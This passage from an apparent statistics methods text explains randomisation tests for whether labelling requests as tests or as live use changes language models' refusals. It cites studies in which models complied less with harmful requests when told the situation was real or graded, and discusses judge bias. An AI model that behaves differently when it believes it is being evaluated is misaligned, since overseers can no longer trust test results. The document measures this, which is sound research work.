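For a language model, the average effect could be taken over the runs in the experiment, the model's underlying probabilities on the same requests, or a wider pool of requests. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model refuses request i under the test label, and qᵢ the probability that it refuses under the live label.

| What the average covers | The weak null |
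|---|---|
| The slots in the experiment | The sum of Yᵢ(test) − Yᵢ(live) over all slots is zero |
| The model's probabilities on these requests | The sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over these requests is zero |
| A pool of requests | The mean of p − q over the pool is zero |

Some of these nulls can be true while others are false. If the model refuses every request with probability 0.5 under either label, the second and third are true. But if there are 24 slots and the two potential outcomes of each slot are independent, the first is true only about 11% of the time, because the total numbers of refusals under the two labels rarely match exactly. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) similarly notes that the average effect can be zero in a population but not in the units an experimenter happens to select.

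### Yes-or-no outcomes

The pool is the simplest case. Suppose an evaluator draws requests from it independently and runs each one once under each label. If the average effect is zero, each discordant pair is equally likely to have a difference of +1 or −1, as with a deterministic model. McNemar's exact test is therefore valid for the average effect in the pool, whether or not the model's output is random.

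#### The average over the runs made

Sudijono and colleagues proved in November 2026 that, for the slots in the experiment, the randomisation test is valid under the weak null in three designs. Each design gives every slot an equal chance of either label.

| How the evaluator assigns labels | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Chooses exactly half the slots at random for the test label | Difference in refusal rates, which gives Fisher's exact test |
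| Flips a separate fair coin for each slot | Centred Horvitz–Thompson statistic |
| Flips a fair coin within each pair of slots | Difference in refusal rates, which gives McNemar's exact test |

The two-sided test is valid at every significance level. The one-sided test, whose null is that the label does not raise the average, is valid at levels up to 50%.

The reason is easiest to see when a separate coin flip assigns each slot its label. Up to a constant, the centred Horvitz–Thompson statistic adds a point for each slot where the model refuses under the test label or answers under the live label, and subtracts a point for every other slot. Suppose the test label causes a refusal in two of twelve slots, prevents a refusal in two others and makes no difference in the other eight. The two slots where it causes a refusal always add a point each, and the two where it prevents one always subtract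 a point each. These four slots cancel out, which leaves a sum of eight random signs.

The randomisation test compares this sum with a sum of twelve random signs, which is more spread out. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the statistic is at least 8. A sum of twelve signs is at least 8 with probability 79/4,096, or 1.9%, and a sum of eight with probability 1/256, or 0.4%, so changes that balance out make false rejections rarer.

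The argument for pairs is similar. The two slots of one request have four potential outcomes. If the test label would cause a refusal in both slots, the pair's difference is +1 however the coin lands. If the label would cause a refusal in the first slot, and the model would refuse in the second under either label, the difference is 0 or +1 with equal probability. When the effects sum to zero over all slots, Sudijono and colleagues can group the pairs so that each group's total is −1, 0 or +1, with +1 and −1 equally likely. There are never more non-zero groups than discordant pairs, so the true distribution of the difference is again less spread out than the test assumes.

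In the example with twelve requests, the one-sided p-value of 0.035 is therefore also valid evidence that the test label raised refusals on average over the 24 slots. The theorem treats the potential outcomes as fixed, so this conclusion covers the runs made and not the model's probabilities.

#### The model's probabilities on the same requests

If runs are independent and the refusal probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ have the same average, the variance of the difference in refusals is

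E(m) − Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where E(m) is the expected number of discordant pairs. McNemar's test in effect uses m as the variance, so in large samples it rejects at most as often as it should.

An exact alternative for small samples is to count the runs that refuse under the test label or answer under the live label. With n requests there are 2n runs, and the expected count is n if the average refusal probability is the same under both labels. A 1956 inequality by Wassily Hoeffding implies that extreme counts are then no more likely than in 2n fair coin flips. In the twelve-request example, the count is 18 out of 24, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.023.

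McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 0.070 for the same data, so Ding's paradox can also occur with two exact tests. However, the coin-flip comparison requires independent runs and a stable model, and it has little power if the model refuses very rarely or almost always.

#### Unequal numbers of runs

Evaluators sometimes send more requests under one label than the other, for example because they already have many runs under the live label. The three theorems do not cover such designs. Sudijono and colleagues prove a weaker result for any design that treats all slots alike. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives a valid p-value for the null that the label does not raise the average. For a two-sided test, the evaluator multiplies the smaller of the two one-sided p-values by four. Sudijono and colleagues expect that a smaller multiplier would be enough.

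The correction is a safeguard for small samples. As Ding notes, the average of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance, so equal averages imply equal variances. The ordinary test is therefore valid for the weak null in large samples even if the groups differ in size.

### Graded scores

Many evaluators score responses on a scale, such as harmfulness from 0 to 10. Sign-flipping then requires the effects in the pool to be symmetric around zero, and an average of zero does not guarantee this. The test can fail badly, as in the earlier example of a deterministic model, and it fails just as badly in the mirror image of that example. Suppose a framing raises the score by 1 on 90% of requests and lowers it by 9 on the other 10%, so the average effect is zero. An evaluator draws ten requests at random.

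| Requests with a difference of −9 | Probability | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 2/1,024 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1/8 |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 1/16 or less |

A nominal 5% test rejects the null about 35% of the time, almost always because the sample contains none of the requests with a large drop. The evaluator then concludes that the framing raises scores. If the drop were 9.5 points instead of 9, the framing would lower scores on average, but the evaluator would still conclude 35% of the time that it raises them. Ritzwoller and colleagues call this a directional, or Type III, error.

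Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that sign-flipping is valid in large samples whenever the effects have a mean of zero and a finite variance. In this example, the false-positive rate falls to about 7% with a hundred requests.

The same problem can arise when an evaluator averages yes-or-no outcomes over several runs. Suppose a test label raises the refusal probability from 0.4 to 0.5 on 90% of requests and lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05 on the rest. With one run per label, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the paired test is exact. With thousands of runs per label, the differences in refusal rates are close to +0.1 and −0.9, a tenth of those in the example above, and the test rejects about 35% of the time with ten requests. More runs make the estimate for each request more precise, but they can't show whether the sample of requests has missed a rare large effect.

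Graded scores can also invalidate the test for the runs made, even when no requests are sampled. Sudijono and colleagues give an example with six slots, in which the experimenter randomly assigns three to each condition. If the two conditions are the two framings, the potential scores are as follows.

| Slots | Score under the test label | Score under the live label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
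| 3 and 4 | ½ | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | ½ | 1 |

The average score is ⅓ under either label. If slots 5 and 6 get the test label along with slot 3 or 4, all three test runs score ½ and all three live runs score 0. No other way of labelling these six scores gives as large a difference, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20. Two of the 20 possible assignments produce this result, so a 5% test rejects 10% of the time. In their milder example for matched pairs, a 5% test rejects at least one time in sixteen.

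### Studentised statistics

Groups of unequal size are a particular problem for graded scores, because a framing can change how variable the scores are without changing their average. Suppose scores have the same mean under both labels, but a standard deviation of 3 under the test label and 1 under the live label. An evaluator makes 20 test runs and 80 live runs, then shuffles the labels and recalculates the difference in means.

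The variance of the real difference is 9/20 + 1/80, or about 0.46. Shuffling gives both groups the same mixture of variable and stable scores, which lowers the variance to about 0.16. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects about 25% of the time. With 80 test runs and 20 live runs, the two variances swap and the test rejects about 0.1% of the time. With 50 of each, the variances are equal.

To correct this, the evaluator can *studentise* the statistic, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error:

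t = (mean under test − mean under live) / √(s²ₜ/nₜ + s²ₗ/nₗ).

Here s²ₜ and s²ₗ are the sample variances under the two labels, and nₜ and nₗ are the numbers of runs. The evaluator recalculates the difference and the standard error after every shuffle. In large samples, the shuffled values of t follow a standard normal distribution, whichever label has more variable scores.

Jason Wu and Peng Ding prove in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* that this test is exact under the sharp null at any sample size. In large samples, it also rejects no more often than the stated level under the weak null for the runs made. It may reject less often, because the standard error tends to be too large when effects differ between units. In their simulations with three or four treatments, five units per treatment were too few for the large-sample theory to apply, but twenty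 were roughly enough.

Ritzwoller and colleagues shifted real earnings data for men and women so that both groups had the same mean, then tested the method on samples from the shifted data. The ordinary test rejected too often, while the studentised test rejected at about the right rate.

Wu and Ding did not prove their result for experiments with many small groups, such as pairs, and the usual paired t statistic would not help there. Flipping the sign of a difference leaves its square unchanged, so the sum of squared differences is the same for every assignment. The absolute value of the t statistic therefore rises with that of the average difference, and both statistics give the same p-value. In the example with ten requests, studentising would still give a p-value of 2/1,024 when all ten differences are +1.

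Cohen and Fogarty propose a method called prepivoting. The evaluator computes a p-value from a large-sample test that is valid for the weak null, then uses one minus that p-value as the statistic in a randomisation test. Like studentising, prepivoting gives a test that is exact for the sharp null and valid in large samples for the weak null. It also works in some settings where studentising is inadequate.

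### The worst case over all outcome tables

Another method gives an exact test of the weak null for the runs made, without relying on large samples. The weak null limits what the missing potential outcomes could be but does not determine them.

1. List every way of filling in the missing outcomes that makes the average effect zero.
2. Treat each completed table as a sharp null and calculate its p-value.
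3. Report the largest of these p-values.

If the weak null is true, the true table is on the list, so the reported p-value is at least as large as the one from the true table. It is therefore 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. Sudijono and colleagues credit the method to Chiba and to Rigdon and Hudgens.

Suppose an evaluator runs one request eight times, four times under each label. If the model refuses all four times under the test label and never under the live label, the test label could not have prevented a refusal in any run. The average effect can then be zero only if the effect on every run is zero. This leaves only one table of potential outcomes to test, and its two-sided p-value is 2/70.

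If the model instead refuses three times under the test label and once under the live label, 28 of the 256 possible tables have an average effect of zero. The largest p-value among these is 34/70, which again comes from the table where the label changes no response.

The number of possible tables doubles with each additional slot. For yes-or-no outcomes, many tables give the same p-value because only the number of slots of each type matters. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) uses this to reduce the number of tests. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (Peng Zhang, 2026) treats the search for the largest p-value as an optimisation problem. For matched pairs, Zhang's results reduce the search to at most two randomisation tests.

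The table with no effects is always on the list, so the worst-case p-value is never smaller than Fisher's for the same statistic. Where Fisher's test is valid for the weak null, the worst-case method is therefore never more powerful than Fisher's test with that statistic.

Sudijono and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with up to 300 units. For matched pairs, Fisher's test was much more powerful than the worst-case method when outcomes were rare, and about equally powerful otherwise. The advantage with rare outcomes could matter to evaluators because some models rarely refuse. Fisher's test was also the most powerful when the two units in each pair were similar, as they are when an evaluator sends the same request twice. Tests based on concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average can differ from its expected value, were generally less powerful.

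The worst-case method is still useful for estimating the size of an effect. The evaluator tests every possible average effect in the same way and keeps each value for which at least one table is not rejected. The smallest and largest values kept are the ends of an exact confidence interval for the average effect over the runs made.

It would also prevent the error in the six-slot example, because the true table is on the list and gives a p-value of 2/20. But with three possible scores, n slots have 3ⁿ possible tables, and the shortcuts from Li and Ding and from Zhang apply only to yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator with few runs can instead choose a threshold in advance and record only whether each score exceeds it. The exact tests for yes-or-no outcomes then apply, but they compare how often scores exceed the threshold rather than the average score.

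## When the framing may affect only some runs or only in one direction

An evaluator may want to compare a test label with a live label without assuming anything about a neutral framing in the same experiment. The null hypothesis that the two labels produce the same response in each run then determines only some of the unobserved responses. The evaluator can still run an exact test by using only the runs and relabellings for which the null determines the responses.

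### Three framings

Suppose an evaluator makes twelve runs of one request and randomly assigns four each to the neutral, test and live framings. The model refuses three of the four test runs and answers the other nine runs. The null is that Yᵢ(test) = Yᵢ(live) for every slot i, with no restriction on Yᵢ(neutral).

Zhang and Zhao call their list of imputable slots the *imputability mapping*, H(z, z*), where z is the real assignment and z* is another possible one. In this example, a slot is on the list if it has the same label in z and z*, or if one label is test and the other is live. The null is partially sharp because a slot that moves from live to neutral is not on the list.

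A *conditional randomisation test* avoids the missing outcomes by considering fewer assignments.

1. Keep the neutral label on the four slots that received it.
2. Relabel the other eight slots in every possible way, with four test labels and four live labels. There are 70 ways.
3. Count the arrangements in which the difference in refusals is at least as large as the real one.

All three refusals carry the test label in 5 of the 70 arrangements, so the one-sided p-value is 0.071.

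Shuffling all twelve labels would give 34,650 arrangements and a p-value of 630/34,650, or 0.018. That p-value is for the null that all three framings have the same effect. The four neutral runs, all answered, pull the overall refusal rate below the rate in the test and live runs, so three refusals under one label look more surprising. Suppose scores have the same mean under all three framings but do not vary under the neutral one. In large samples, a nominal 5% test that shuffles all the labels then finds a difference between test and live about 11% of the time, even if those two framings have identical effects.

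Social scientists often encounter this kind of null. In *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments*, Basse, Ding and colleagues (2021) consider company heads assigned at random to discussion groups of three. Each can meet zero, one or two heads of large firms, and comparing two of these situations gives no information about the third. As with two framings, the relabellings must follow the design. Suppose an evaluator sends each of twelve requests once under each of three framings, in random order. With the neutral runs held fixed, the other two labels can be swapped or left alone within each request, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements.

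#### Why the conditional test is exact

The 34,650 assignments fall into 495 sets, one for each choice of the four neutral slots, and each set contains 70 assignments. Within a set, the null determines every response the test needs, so the usual proof applies and the error rate is at most α. Because this holds for every set, the overall error rate is also at most α.

Zhang and Zhao prove the same result for any way of dividing the assignments into sets that do not overlap. The "balanced permutation test" does not meet this condition, because it compares the real assignment only with those that keep the treatment for exactly half of the treated units. Suppose four runs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the two treated runs are those that score 3 and 4. None of the four balanced assignments gives as large a difference, so the p-value is zero. This happens in one of the six possible assignments, so the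 test rejects a true null 17% of the time.

The evaluator can still use the neutral runs to choose a scoring threshold or a test statistic after the experiment. This does not affect the test's validity, because the neutral runs' labels and responses are the same in all 70 arrangements.

In this example, the choice of runs depends on the labels they received. Some earlier methods would have required the evaluator to choose runs without regard to the labels and include some neutral ones. Basse, Feller and Toulis (2018), in *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units*, prove that the choice can depend on the labels if the redraws account for this. In a trial to reduce absences from Philadelphia schools, their test had about a third more power than the alternatives.

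#### Comparing every pair

An evaluator who wants to compare all three pairs of framings can first test the null that all three have the same effect. If the test rejects it, the evaluator can test each pair at the 5% level without correction. The chance of any false rejection is at most 5%. If two of the pairwise nulls are true, all three framings have the same effect, and the first test limits the error rate. Otherwise, at most one pairwise null is true, so at most one pairwise test can falsely reject.

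This limits how often the whole procedure makes an error, but not how often the pairwise tests do so in experiments that reach the second stage. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (Yanagi, 2026) controls the second error rate for experiments in which one person's treatment may affect another. Its tests use only relabellings that would have given the same first-stage result.

### Labels earlier in a conversation

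A label in the first message of a conversation stays there, so it may still affect the model's third reply. Medical researchers have a similar problem in stepped-wedge trials, where groups start a treatment at different, randomly chosen times and then stay on it. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Multiple conditional randomization tests*, test whether the treatment has an effect after a given delay.

Suppose an evaluator scripts twelve four-turn conversations and inserts a test label at a randomly chosen turn in each, with three conversations assigned to each turn. The null hypothesis is that the label has no effect on the reply one turn later. The second reply provides one test of this hypothesis.

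| Label first appears at | State at the second reply | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Labelled one turn earlier | Compare |
| Turn 2 | Labelled in the same turn | Leave out |
| Turn 3 or 4 | Not yet labelled | Compare |

The evaluator compares three labelled conversations with six unlabelled ones, which allows 84 arrangements. For the third reply, the evaluator compares labels at turn 2 with labels at turn 4, which allows 20 arrangements.

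Because both tests use the conversations labelled at turn 4, their p-values may not be independent. Zhang and Zhao solve this by discarding some comparisons. The evaluator would compare conversations labelled at turn 1 only with those labelled at turn 3, and conversations labelled at turn 2 only with those labelled at turn 4. The two p-values are then jointly valid, and the evaluator can combine them with standard methods for independent tests. However, discarding comparisons reduces the number of arrangements in the first test from 84 to 20.

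The method assumes that replies do not depend on later labels, which is certain for a language model because later messages are not yet in its input. The estimated effect includes any change the label made to the model's earlier reply, since that reply is also in the conversation.

Testing the current label is easier if the evaluator flips a coin for the label at every turn. They can then keep each conversation's earlier labels fixed and redraw only the current one, so earlier labels can have any effect on the reply and every conversation remains usable.

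### Choosing a subset of requests

The null that a label changes no response to chemistry requests is also partially sharp, because it allows any effect on other requests. The test is exact if the evaluator chooses the topic before seeing any responses and relabels only runs on that topic. Zhang and Gao (2025) warn in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis* that small subgroups give little power. With one pair of runs per request, four requests cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/16.

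The test remains valid if requests are chosen after seeing the responses, provided the selection rule does not use the runs' labels. Under the sharp null, relabelling leaves the responses unchanged, so such a rule would pick the same requests however the labels were assigned. McNemar's test uses this kind of rule when it keeps only discordant pairs, because whether two responses differ does not depend on which came from the test label.

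A rule for dropping requests that uses the labels can make the test badly wrong, even if the rule sounds reasonable. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a test label adds safety warnings to answers that normally lack them, and therefore drops every request whose live copy contains a warning. Every remaining discordant pair then has its warning in the test copy. If the label has no effect and there were ten discordant pairs at the start, at least five remain 62% of the time, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/32 or less. Dropping runs that the model refused can cause a similar error, because the label may have caused the refusals.

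To avoid this, the evaluator can run every request once under the live label before the experiment and choose requests using only those responses. The experiment then uses new runs.

#### Searching for affected requests

Suppose the evaluator instead compares many topics and picks the one with the largest difference. Testing that topic as if it were the only candidate would make the p-value too small. One solution is to use the largest difference among all topics as the test statistic and repeat the search after every relabelling. This test is exact for the null that the label changes no response on any topic, but a rejection does not establish which topic the label affects.

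The evaluator can answer the narrower question by splitting the sample, using the labels of some requests to find a promising topic and then testing that topic on the rest. Because the evaluator assigned labels to the two parts independently, the search gives no information about the labels in the second part.

Zhang and Gao use sample splitting for subgroups specified in advance. They use part of the sample to estimate how the effect varies with the units' characteristics, then use this estimate to design a more powerful statistic for the rest. Using the same labels for both steps could invalidate the p-values.

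Their method, AdaSplit, also chooses how to split the sample. It can use every unit's characteristics and outcome, but not the treatments of the units it reserves for testing. It tends to reserve units whose outcome strongly suggests which treatment they received, because these contribute most to the test's power. In simulations, it was more powerful than splitting at random or not estimating the effect at all. An evaluator could apply the same method to requests, using features such as topic and length.

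### Effects in one direction

The *bounded null* for a test label is that it raises no outcome:

Yᵢ(test) ≤ Yᵢ(live) for every slot i.

Because this null allows the label to lower any number of outcomes by any amount, it leaves many unobserved responses undetermined. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) proves that the ordinary one-sided test is often exact for it anyway. One sufficient condition is that the statistic is *effect-increasing*, meaning that it never falls when a test run's outcome rises or a live run's outcome falls. The difference in means and sums of ranks meet this condition.

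The evaluator carries out the test as before, copying each observed response into the empty cell. Suppose the bounded null is true.

1. If a relabelling changes a live run to a test run, the copied outcome is at least as high as the true one.
2. If it changes a test run to a live run, the copied outcome is no higher than the true one.
3. Both errors can only raise an effect-increasing statistic, so every comparison value is at least as large as it should be.
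4. The observed statistic uses only real outcomes, so it is correct.

The reported p-value is therefore at least as large as the one the evaluator would calculate from the complete table of potential outcomes. That p-value is valid, so the reported one is too.

Some common statistics lack this guarantee. The absolute difference in means, used for two-sided tests, rises when the label lowers many outcomes. A studentised difference can fall when one test score rises sharply, because the standard error also rises.

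Rejecting the bounded null supports the conclusion that the label raised at least one slot's outcome. This holds for graded scores and samples of any size, unlike conclusions about the average effect. In the earlier six-slot example, the randomisation test rejected a true weak null too often. But the label raised two slots' scores, so rejecting the bounded null would have been correct.

The result also applies to a model's refusal probabilities. Suppose runs are independent and the test label does not raise the probability of refusal on any request. The data then have the same distribution as if each slot had one random number, the same under both labels, and refused whenever that number was below the refusal probability under the assigned label. In that case the test label never causes a refusal, so the bounded null is true and the test is valid. If runs are independent, a rejection is therefore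 evidence that the test label raises the refusal probability on at least one request.

The evaluator can combine this method with the three-framing test by relabelling only the test and live runs and using a one-sided, effect-increasing statistic. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* combines methods in a similar way for experiments that treat different proportions of people in different groups.

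### How many runs a framing affects

For graded scores, the evaluator can also check whether the label raised any score by more than some amount c, by subtracting c from every test score before shuffling. Repeating the test for many values of c gives a lower confidence limit for the largest effect. Analysts usually report the same limit under the assumption that the effect is constant, but it holds for the largest effect without that assumption.

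The same approach can give a lower limit on the number of runs affected. To test whether the label raised at most j scores, Caughey and colleagues suppose that it raised the j highest test scores by an unlimited amount. Those runs could then have had the lowest scores without the label, so the evaluator moves them to the bottom of the ranking and recalculates the statistic. This arrangement is the most favourable to the null, so its p-value is valid whichever runs the label actually affected.

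Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns five of ten runs to the test label and the other five to the live label, then scores each response for caution. All five test runs score higher than all five live runs. The Wilcoxon statistic is the sum of the test runs' ranks. The Stephenson statistic with s = 3 counts the groups of three runs in which a test run scores highest.

| Scores supposedly raised | Ranks of the test runs | Wilcoxon p-value | Stephenson p-value |
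|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 0.345 | 0.127 |

With 95% confidence, the Stephenson statistic shows that the label raises the scores of at least two of the ten runs, while the Wilcoxon statistic shows only that it raises at least one. Caughey and colleagues prove that the limits for every number of runs and every size of effect hold simultaneously, so the evaluator can report them all without correcting for multiple comparisons.

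Using ranks is important here because a difference in means could depend almost entirely on one run. If the label may have had an unlimited effect on a test run, that run's score without the label could have been extremely low. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (2026) finds that, in one class of designs, statistics with this weakness cannot reject at any level below 25%, and uses ranks instead.

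#### Requests sent in pairs

A yes-or-no outcome can rise by at most one, so the difference in refusals works as a test statistic. In the earlier example with twelve requests, the discordant pairs split seven to one. The one-sided p-value is 0.035, so we reject the null that the label caused no refusals.

To test whether the label caused at most one refusal, the evaluator changes one refusal under the test label to an answer. Changing one in a discordant pair leaves a split of six to one, with a p-value of 0.063. If the model refused both copies of another request, changing that pair's test copy gives a split of seven to two, with a p-value of 0.090. The evaluator must use the larger p-value for the test to be valid.

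To test whether the label caused at most two refusals, the evaluator changes the refusals in two discordant pairs, which leaves a split of five to one and a p-value of 0.109. The evaluator can therefore be 90% confident that the label would cause a refusal in at least two of the 24 slots.

For graded scores, *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022) extends the ranking method to pairs and larger groups. Finding the most favourable arrangement then means solving a version of the knapsack problem, a standard optimisation problem.

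#### Limits of the count

These lower limits can be far below the true number. The method computes them as if all the runs with large effects had received the test label, although random assignment would usually divide those runs between the labels. Chen and Li (2024) reduce this problem in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*. One of their methods sets separate limits for treated and control units, then combines them.

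For a model with random output, the number of affected slots also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers, which we cannot learn from the data. The confidence statement is valid for any sampler.

### When only a few requests respond

A difference in averages has little power when most requests contribute only noise. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 requests under both framings, and random variation alone produces 30 discordant pairs, split evenly. The label causes refusals on five other requests. The split is then 20 to 15, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.25. Without the noise, it would be five to zero, with a p-value of 0.031. Preliminary runs could help the evaluator exclude requests whose outcomes vary a lot even under the same framing.

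With graded scores, a statistic that gives more weight to the highest scores can help. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 test runs and 20 live runs. The live scores average 4, and none is above 8. Five test runs score 9 and the other fifteen average 2, so the test mean is 3.75. The test mean minus the live mean is negative, and the one-sided p-value for higher test scores is above 0.5.

However, five test runs score higher than every live run. If the evaluator had chosen this count as the statistic in advance, the p-value would be 0.024, the chance that the five highest scores all carry the test label. The count is effect-increasing, so the result is evidence that the label raised at least one score, even though the test mean is lower. If only four test runs had scored higher than every live run, the p-value would be 0.053.

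The Stephenson statistic is a less extreme version of this count. With s = 2, it is almost equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, and larger values of s give more weight to the highest scores. Caughey and colleagues compared the statistics in simulations with 120 units. When the average effect was zero or negative, the difference in means and the Wilcoxon statistic almost never detected the units with positive effects, but the Stephenson statistic could. The Wilcoxon statistic is a better choice when the effect is nearly the same for every unit.

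They recommend s = 10, because a very large s makes the test sensitive to a single outlier. They also cite Conover and Salsburg, who found that a value of 5 or 6 was best when only a small fraction of treated units respond. The evaluator has to choose s before seeing the results. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests that combine several values of s, so that the result depends less on any one choice.

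In another of Caughey and colleagues' simulations, the treatment raised the outcome by 2 for 95% of the 120 units and lowered it by 50 for the rest, which made the average effect negative. The 90% lower limit for the number of units with a positive effect averaged 35.8. This was very conservative, since the true number was 114, but it still showed that some units benefited despite the negative average effect.

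## When the framing may change one feature of the response but not another

A test label may make every answer longer or more formal, while the evaluator only wants to know whether it changes refusals. The null hypothesis that the label changes no refusals doesn't specify the wording of the unobserved responses. The randomisation test is still exact if the only feature of a response used in its statistic is whether it is a refusal.

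### The condition and its proof

Let g be a feature, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The *feature-level sharp null* is

g(Yᵢ(test)) = g(Yᵢ(live)) for every slot i.

If the statistic depends only on the assignment and the scores g(Y₁), …, g(Yₙ), the test is exact under this null.

1. Treat the score as the outcome, so that Vᵢ = g(Yᵢ). Each slot has potential outcomes Vᵢ(test) and Vᵢ(live).
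2. Under the null these are equal, so each observed score supplies the missing one. The null is fully sharp for V, although it is not sharp for the whole response.
3. The statistic is therefore a fixed function of the assignment, and the evaluator can compute it for every assignment.
4. The proof for the ordinary sharp null requires nothing else, so P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

This agrees with Zhang and Zhao's general theorem, which requires the null to determine the statistic but not every outcome. If the model's output is random, it is enough for the joint distribution of the scores to be the same for every assignment.

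Suppose an evaluator runs one request twelve times, six labelled as a test and six as live. The model refuses in four test runs and two live runs, and every test response is longer than every live one. The one-sided p-value is 262/924 (0.28) for refusals and 1/924 (0.001) for length. These results do not conflict, and the p-value for refusals would be the same even if the test label had added a thousand words to every response.

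An evaluator can easily break the condition by using a second feature to select or adjust the data. Suppose refusals are 20 words long and answers are 100 words long under the live label, and the test label adds 50 words to both. The evaluator makes 20 runs under each label, and the model refuses six times under each. To leave out short replies, the evaluator compares refusal rates only among responses of more than 60 words. This keeps all 20 test runs but only the 14 live runs that were answered, so the refusal rate is 30% under the test label and 0% under the live label. Shuffling the labels gives a p-value of about 0.01, even though the label changed no refusals. Scoring only the answered runs carries the same risk. Adjusting for the topic of the request is safe because the label cannot affect the topic.

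### What the scorer can see

If the scorer sees the label, the score g(y, z) depends on both the response y and the label z. The scores g(y, test) and g(y, live) may then differ even for identical text. The test is still exact for the null that the label changes no scores, but that null can be false because of the scorer alone.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured this kind of effect. A model answered a question after reading the views of six simulated people, and judge models rated its answer both with and without being shown those views. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B tended to rate the same answer higher when shown six correct views and lower when shown six wrong ones. Ratings from four of the other five judges shifted in the opposite direction, and the fifth judge's ratings barely changed. The choice of judge could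 therefore make the effect of the six views look larger or smaller. Guerra and colleagues compare hiding the views from the judge to blinding in clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often do not know who received which treatment.

A label alone can have a large effect on a judge's decisions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries from the same language model, one labelled as a language model's and the other as an older method's. With the basic prompt, the labels shifted 29% to 51% of the judges' decisions towards the side they favoured. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a cue asserting a verdict moves a judge most when it is in the system prompt or the final user message. An evaluator who pastes the whole original prompt into the judge's instructions could therefore put the framing where it has the most influence.

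Hiding the label may not be enough, because a model that reads a test label may mention the test in its response. Similarly, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) made its comparison of answers with citations secondary because the citations could reveal which company's system wrote an answer. The table shows how this problem affects a test for refusals.

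| Scorer | Label changes nothing in the response | Label changes the wording but no refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text and responds only to whether it is a refusal | Exact | Exact |
| Reads the text and also responds to mentions of a test | Exact | May reject too often |
| Reads the text and the label | May reject too often | May reject too often |

One remedy is to remove such clues before scoring. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared six models' answers to safety questions with and without scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. Before a model judge scored any response, software removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model. This step mattered for only 19.3% of the observations, because a fixed program extracted the multiple-choice answers in the rest. Removing clues can also cause errors. For example,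 a rule that deletes every sentence containing "test" would delete the refusal "I can't help with this test".

If a judge scores all the test responses before its provider updates it and the control responses afterwards, the scores can depend on the label even when the responses do not. Scoring the responses in random order, with a separate call for each, prevents this. Randomness in the judge's own output does not invalidate the test if it does not depend on the label.

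Even a blinded scorer makes mistakes. Heng and Shaw (2022) study randomised experiments with misclassified outcomes and calculate how accurate the scores must be to guarantee that the true outcomes would lead to the same conclusion. In the example with twelve requests, if one response scored as a refusal under the test framing was really an answer, the one-sided p-value could rise from 0.035 to 0.063. A scorer that is right on 23 of the 24 responses (96%) is therefore not accurate enough to guarantee the conclusion.

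### A keyword rule and a model judge on 35 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* shows how much a result can depend on the scorer. The study tested 35 open models on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, both as written and under four framings. A keyword rule and a model judge, gpt-5.4-nano, measured how often the models complied. The judge scored 19,775 responses, which is 113 for each combination of model and framing.

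| Framing | Compliance, model judge | Compliance, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Graded response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

The two averages are almost identical for the requests as written, so comparing them there would not have revealed a problem. Telling models that the situation was real lowered compliance by 5.8 percentage points when scored by the judge, but by only 0.6 when scored by the keyword rule. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it by 4.8 and 0.5 points respectively. These differences explain why, as mentioned earlier, the judge's scores produced 21 significant comparisons and the rule's only one.

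The study concludes that the rule masks real effects, which is plausible because a model can withhold harmful content without using a stock refusal phrase. But if the judge read the framing along with the response, it may have applied a stricter standard to requests described as real. People could settle the question by scoring a sample of responses without seeing the framings. To check the pipeline, the study also sent identical copies of 120 harmless prompts, and compliance never differed by more than 0.83 points, or one prompt. That check does not resolve the disagreement, because the prompts were harmless and the framing did not change.

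The average difference between the graded and real framings was small under both scorers, at 1.0 point for the judge and 0.1 for the rule. This comparison matters most for whether a benchmark predicts ordinary use, but averages over 35 models can hide opposite effects in individual models.

Gringras also found that replacing the model judge with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

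### Opposite questions

Sometimes consistent behaviour requires different answers under the two framings. If a model answers "yes" to "Is this fine?", it should answer "no" to "Is this problematic?". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the null is

Yᵢ(problematic) = 1 − Yᵢ(fine) for every slot i.

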